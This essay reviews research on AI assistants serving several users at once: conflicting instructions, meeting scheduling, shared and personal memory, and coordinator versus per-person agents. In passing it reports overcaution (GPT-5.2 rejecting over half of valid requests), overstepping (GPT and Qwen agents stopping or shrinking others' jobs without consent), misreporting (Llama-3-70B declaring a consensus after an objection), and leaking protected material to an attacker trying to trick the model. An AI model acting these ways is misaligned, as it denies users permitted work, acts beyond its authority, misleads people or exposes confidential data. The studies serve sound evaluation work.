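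The Muses-Bench paper describes the assistant's task as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities, as in a multi-principal assistance game, but the benchmark specifies the weights, utilities and permitted actions in advance. Each user has a stated role and, in the test of conflicting instructions, an authority level. This is like telling the robot that Ana wants it to be quiet, Ben wants it to be quick, and Ana outranks Ben. The benchmark tests whether a model can apply such rules, not whether it can learn the users' reward functions or how much Ana's wishes should count against Ben's.

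In one scenario, a chief executive orders a halt to developing new models and wants an announcement drafted, while an engineer wants to continue the work and post updates on a personal blog. The model first lists the requests it accepts. Its selection score, called F1, is twice the number of correctly accepted requests, divided by the number it accepted plus the number it should have accepted. If two requests are valid and the model accepts both plus a third, it scores 0.8. A second score measures whether the model then carries out the valid requests, including checkable details such as a 100-word limit.

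Most models carried out instructions less accurately when the requests conflicted.

| Model | Accuracy with compatible requests | Accuracy with conflicting requests |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64% | 50% |

GPT-5.6-Sol scored 96.9 out of 100 for selecting the right requests, so its errors mostly came after that step. GPT-5.2 scored only 57.1 on selection, compared with 94.5 for the older GPT-5.1, and rejected more than half of the requests it should have accepted.

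In this test, the model receives all the messages together and replies once. It never has to detect a change of user or stop following an earlier preference, so the falls in the table are weak evidence of how well a model would perform if Ben took over halfway through a task.

### Taking the other people away

The compatible and conflicting requests also came from different scenarios, so some of the gap could come from harder tasks. Yang and colleagues checked this with four models by rerunning the conflicts with only the request of a person with the most authority. If the competing messages were causing the errors, accuracy should have risen.

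They ran a similar check on meeting scheduling. Normally, the assistant asks each participant about their availability and has to find a time that suits everyone who must attend. In the simplified version, the constraints are the same, but one organiser answers for all the participants, using their calendars.

| Model | Conflict, everyone's messages | Conflict, top person only | Scheduling, several speakers | Scheduling, one organiser |
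|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 73.6% | 66.5% | 66.4% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3% | 77.7% | 63.0% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.7% | 55.5% | 50.0% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.2% | 71.2% | 68.9% | 90.3% |

Removing the other people's instructions helped two models, made no real difference to a third and hurt Claude-Sonnet-4.5, possibly because the other messages contain context that the model needs. So the lower accuracy under conflict isn't always due to the conflict.

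The scheduling result is much more consistent. The scheduling columns cover meetings where participants gave their availability at the start. When participants revealed it only on request, a single organiser still raised success by 15 to 30 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that keeping track of separate people is the main difficulty. That seems right for these four models, but using a single organiser also removes several simulated participants, which can make mistakes. When the researchers used a weaker model to play the participants, success fell by 3 to 28 points.

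GLM-5.3 had the highest scheduling success rate of the 26 models, 80.1%. It succeeded 85.2% of the time when people gave their availability at the start and 75.0% when it had to ask for it. Claude-Sonnet-5 scored 69.4% overall and GPT-5.6-Sol 68.5%. Scores are rising quickly. Claude-3.5-Haiku, from 2024, succeeded 32.2% of the time. Llama-3-70B, a weaker model, often chose a time before hearing from everyone, and in one case it declared a consensus after a participant had explicitly objected.

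A third test shows that one person's presence can change how the assistant treats another. The assistant guards confidential information that only some people may see, while others try to trick it. GPT-5.2 served authorised people properly over 99% of the time when they were alone with it, and about 60% of the time when they shared the conversation with others. But it leaked protected material in 32% of conversations alone with an attacker, and in none where authorised people were also present. An assistant's record with individual users is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat the same people in a group.

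Models may also apply a default ranking of users. In another variant, the researchers gave the most authority to people with junior job titles and explained that authority followed ownership of the task. Three models were unaffected, but Claude-Sonnet-4.5 lost 6.7 points, which suggests that it partly relied on seniority. An assistant that favors senior staff even when told otherwise may well do so when it has been given no rule.

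### What to share and what to keep personal

Assistants that serve many people can use what they learn from one person to help others. If Ana's assistant finds a way around a software fault, for example, Ben's can reuse it. The same reasoning does not justify pooling her preferences with his.

In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested this with five simulated users and seven AI agents, each made up of a language model and the software that runs it. The agents worked on coding, spreadsheet and similar tasks, and wrote a short document after each one. Every user had four preferences about the document: its filename, date format, section order and one kind of markup to avoid. The users stated these only in the first round, so the agents had to rely on memory afterwards.

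The researchers' own system, MIXUA, has four kinds of memory, since a lesson can be open to one user or all users, and to one agent or all agents. Before storing anything, the system splits each task's record into a reusable part and a protected part and gives each to a separate writer. Whatever comes from the protected part can go only into memories that belong to the user whose task it was.

| Type of memory | Tasks passed in the third round | Stated preferences followed |
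|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 11% |
| Separate for each user and agent | 77.6% | 80% |
| Separate for each user | 80.4% | 37% |
| One memory for everybody | 85.5% | 11% |
| One memory for everybody, including protected material | 86.9% | 15% |
| All four kinds (MIXUA) | 88.1% | 90% |

A single memory shared by all users made the agents much better at their tasks, but they followed personal preferences no more often than agents with no memory. The fairest comparison is with the version that also received protected material, which still followed preferences only 15% of the time. Its notes could name the user they applied to, so in principle it could have stored every preference correctly.

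The 37% for one memory per user probably arises because these users wanted different things from different agents. Wang and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a wordy agent to be brief and a terse one to give more detail. That person may want the same length from both. If so, the two instructions differ because of how each agent already behaves, just as the ratings of the virtual dog depended on how it was already behaving.

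MIXUA protected private facts better than preferences. The researchers planted personal information, such as a half-completed loan application, in the agents' files. In at most 0.02% of their checks, they found some of it in a memory that other users' agents could read. One user's preferences appeared in another's memory in 4.8% of checks, or 0.9% with a different memory writer and a regular review of the notes.

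*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division between shared and personal information. Its system, ShareMem, shares procedures between users, along with reminders of which preferences to check, but keeps the preferences themselves in each user's own memory. For example, an agent might follow a shared note to look up the user's naming convention before it writes code, but the convention is stored only in that user's memory. This is close to a reward function with shared features and personal weights, except that both parts are written in words.

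For comparison, the researchers built a version of ShareMem that also retrieved other users' preferences, labelled with their source and marked as hints. This lowered the scores of all four models tested on coding to a person's requirements. Gemma 4-26B scored 57.6 out of 100 with ShareMem and 50.1 with everyone's preferences, below its score of 56.9 with the user's own preferences and no shared procedures.

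Part of the problem is that other users' preferences can crowd out the current user's. The comparison system retrieved ten preferences at a time and reserved seven places for the current user. When preferences were instead chosen by similarity alone, fewer than two of the ten belonged to the current user on average, and performance fell. Even with the reservation, some agents applied another user's preference, although the prompt labelled its source, identified the current user and included an instruction not to do this. Labelled feedback makes it possible to keep Ana's preferences separate from Ben's, but a language model given both can still confuse them.

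Shared procedures also have limits. On a web-browsing test, the proportion of steps completed correctly was 4.1 percentage points higher with ShareMem than with separate memories for each user when the user's own agent had no experience of the website. The gain fell to 1.3 points when the agent had experience of about half the sites it needed, and disappeared with nearly complete experience. Poor examples also did more damage when users shared them. Replacing human demonstrations with the agents' own attempts lowered accuracy by 5.9 points with ShareMem and by 1.5 points with separate memories.

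In both studies, each result was for one person, so that person's preferences were the right ones to use. A report in a team channel goes to everyone, and it can't be both a table and a page of prose. A single note for the whole channel is reasonable for such reports, and the team's main problem is agreeing on what the note should say. The experiments give a stronger reason not to use a channel's notes for one member's individual requests.

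### One agent for everybody or one each

Giving each person their own agent would keep preferences separate by design, but when the agents have to share something, they can serve the group worse than a single agent would. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found this in 77 simulated scenarios, comparing a coordinator, a single agent that receives everyone's requests, with a team in which each agent serves one person. Only some of the teams could exchange messages.

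There were four settings. Researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs, programmers shared the machines that test code before a release, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and groups of friends or travellers shared an order or a booking. In each, there was too little for everyone to get what they wanted. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, with teams that could exchange messages:

| What people shared | What the score measures | Coordinator | One agent each |
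|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for AI jobs | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Machines for testing code | Value of code released, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |

In the fourth setting, one person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator followed it about twice as often as the teams did.

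With the shared budget, many agents never acted. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

With group orders, timing was a large part of the problem. The agent that placed the order had been sent the special request in 94–99% of cases, but the request had reached the text the agent was working from in only 47–67%. Agents honoured the request 56–68% of the time when it was in that text, compared with 19–36% otherwise. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded. Rerunning them without the block fixed 46%, so the block accounts for only part of the recovery.

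Other fixes let teams overtake the coordinator. In budget teams of four and eight, but not sixteen, it was enough to add an agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to rank everyone's work by value. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3% across all scenarios after each agent received firmer instructions, such as to book an urgent patient before ending the call. This shows that much of the teams' failure had little to do with the number of agents. The coordinator scored 84.3% without those instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that a well-instructed team beats a well-instructed coordinator.

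This fits the scheduling results from Muses-Bench, although the tasks differ. A single agent does best when one person speaks for the group and worse when it has to follow several people. Several agents that each follow one person can do worse still.

The coordinator had some advantages that it might lack in a real team. It saw everything the users said, but real people may not want a colleague's agent to know about their medication or their budget. The simulated users' needs were also fixed in advance, whereas real people would have a reason to exaggerate if they knew that one agent was ranking their jobs by importance. The same problem arises with any robot that adds up reported rewards. The researchers decided how much each job was worth, and the agents had to infer this from deadlines and consequences in the users' messages. That is closer to learning what people want than anything in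 Muses-Bench. However, in scoring the agents, the researchers still assumed that the group wants the highest total value, and a programmer whose code missed the release might not agree.
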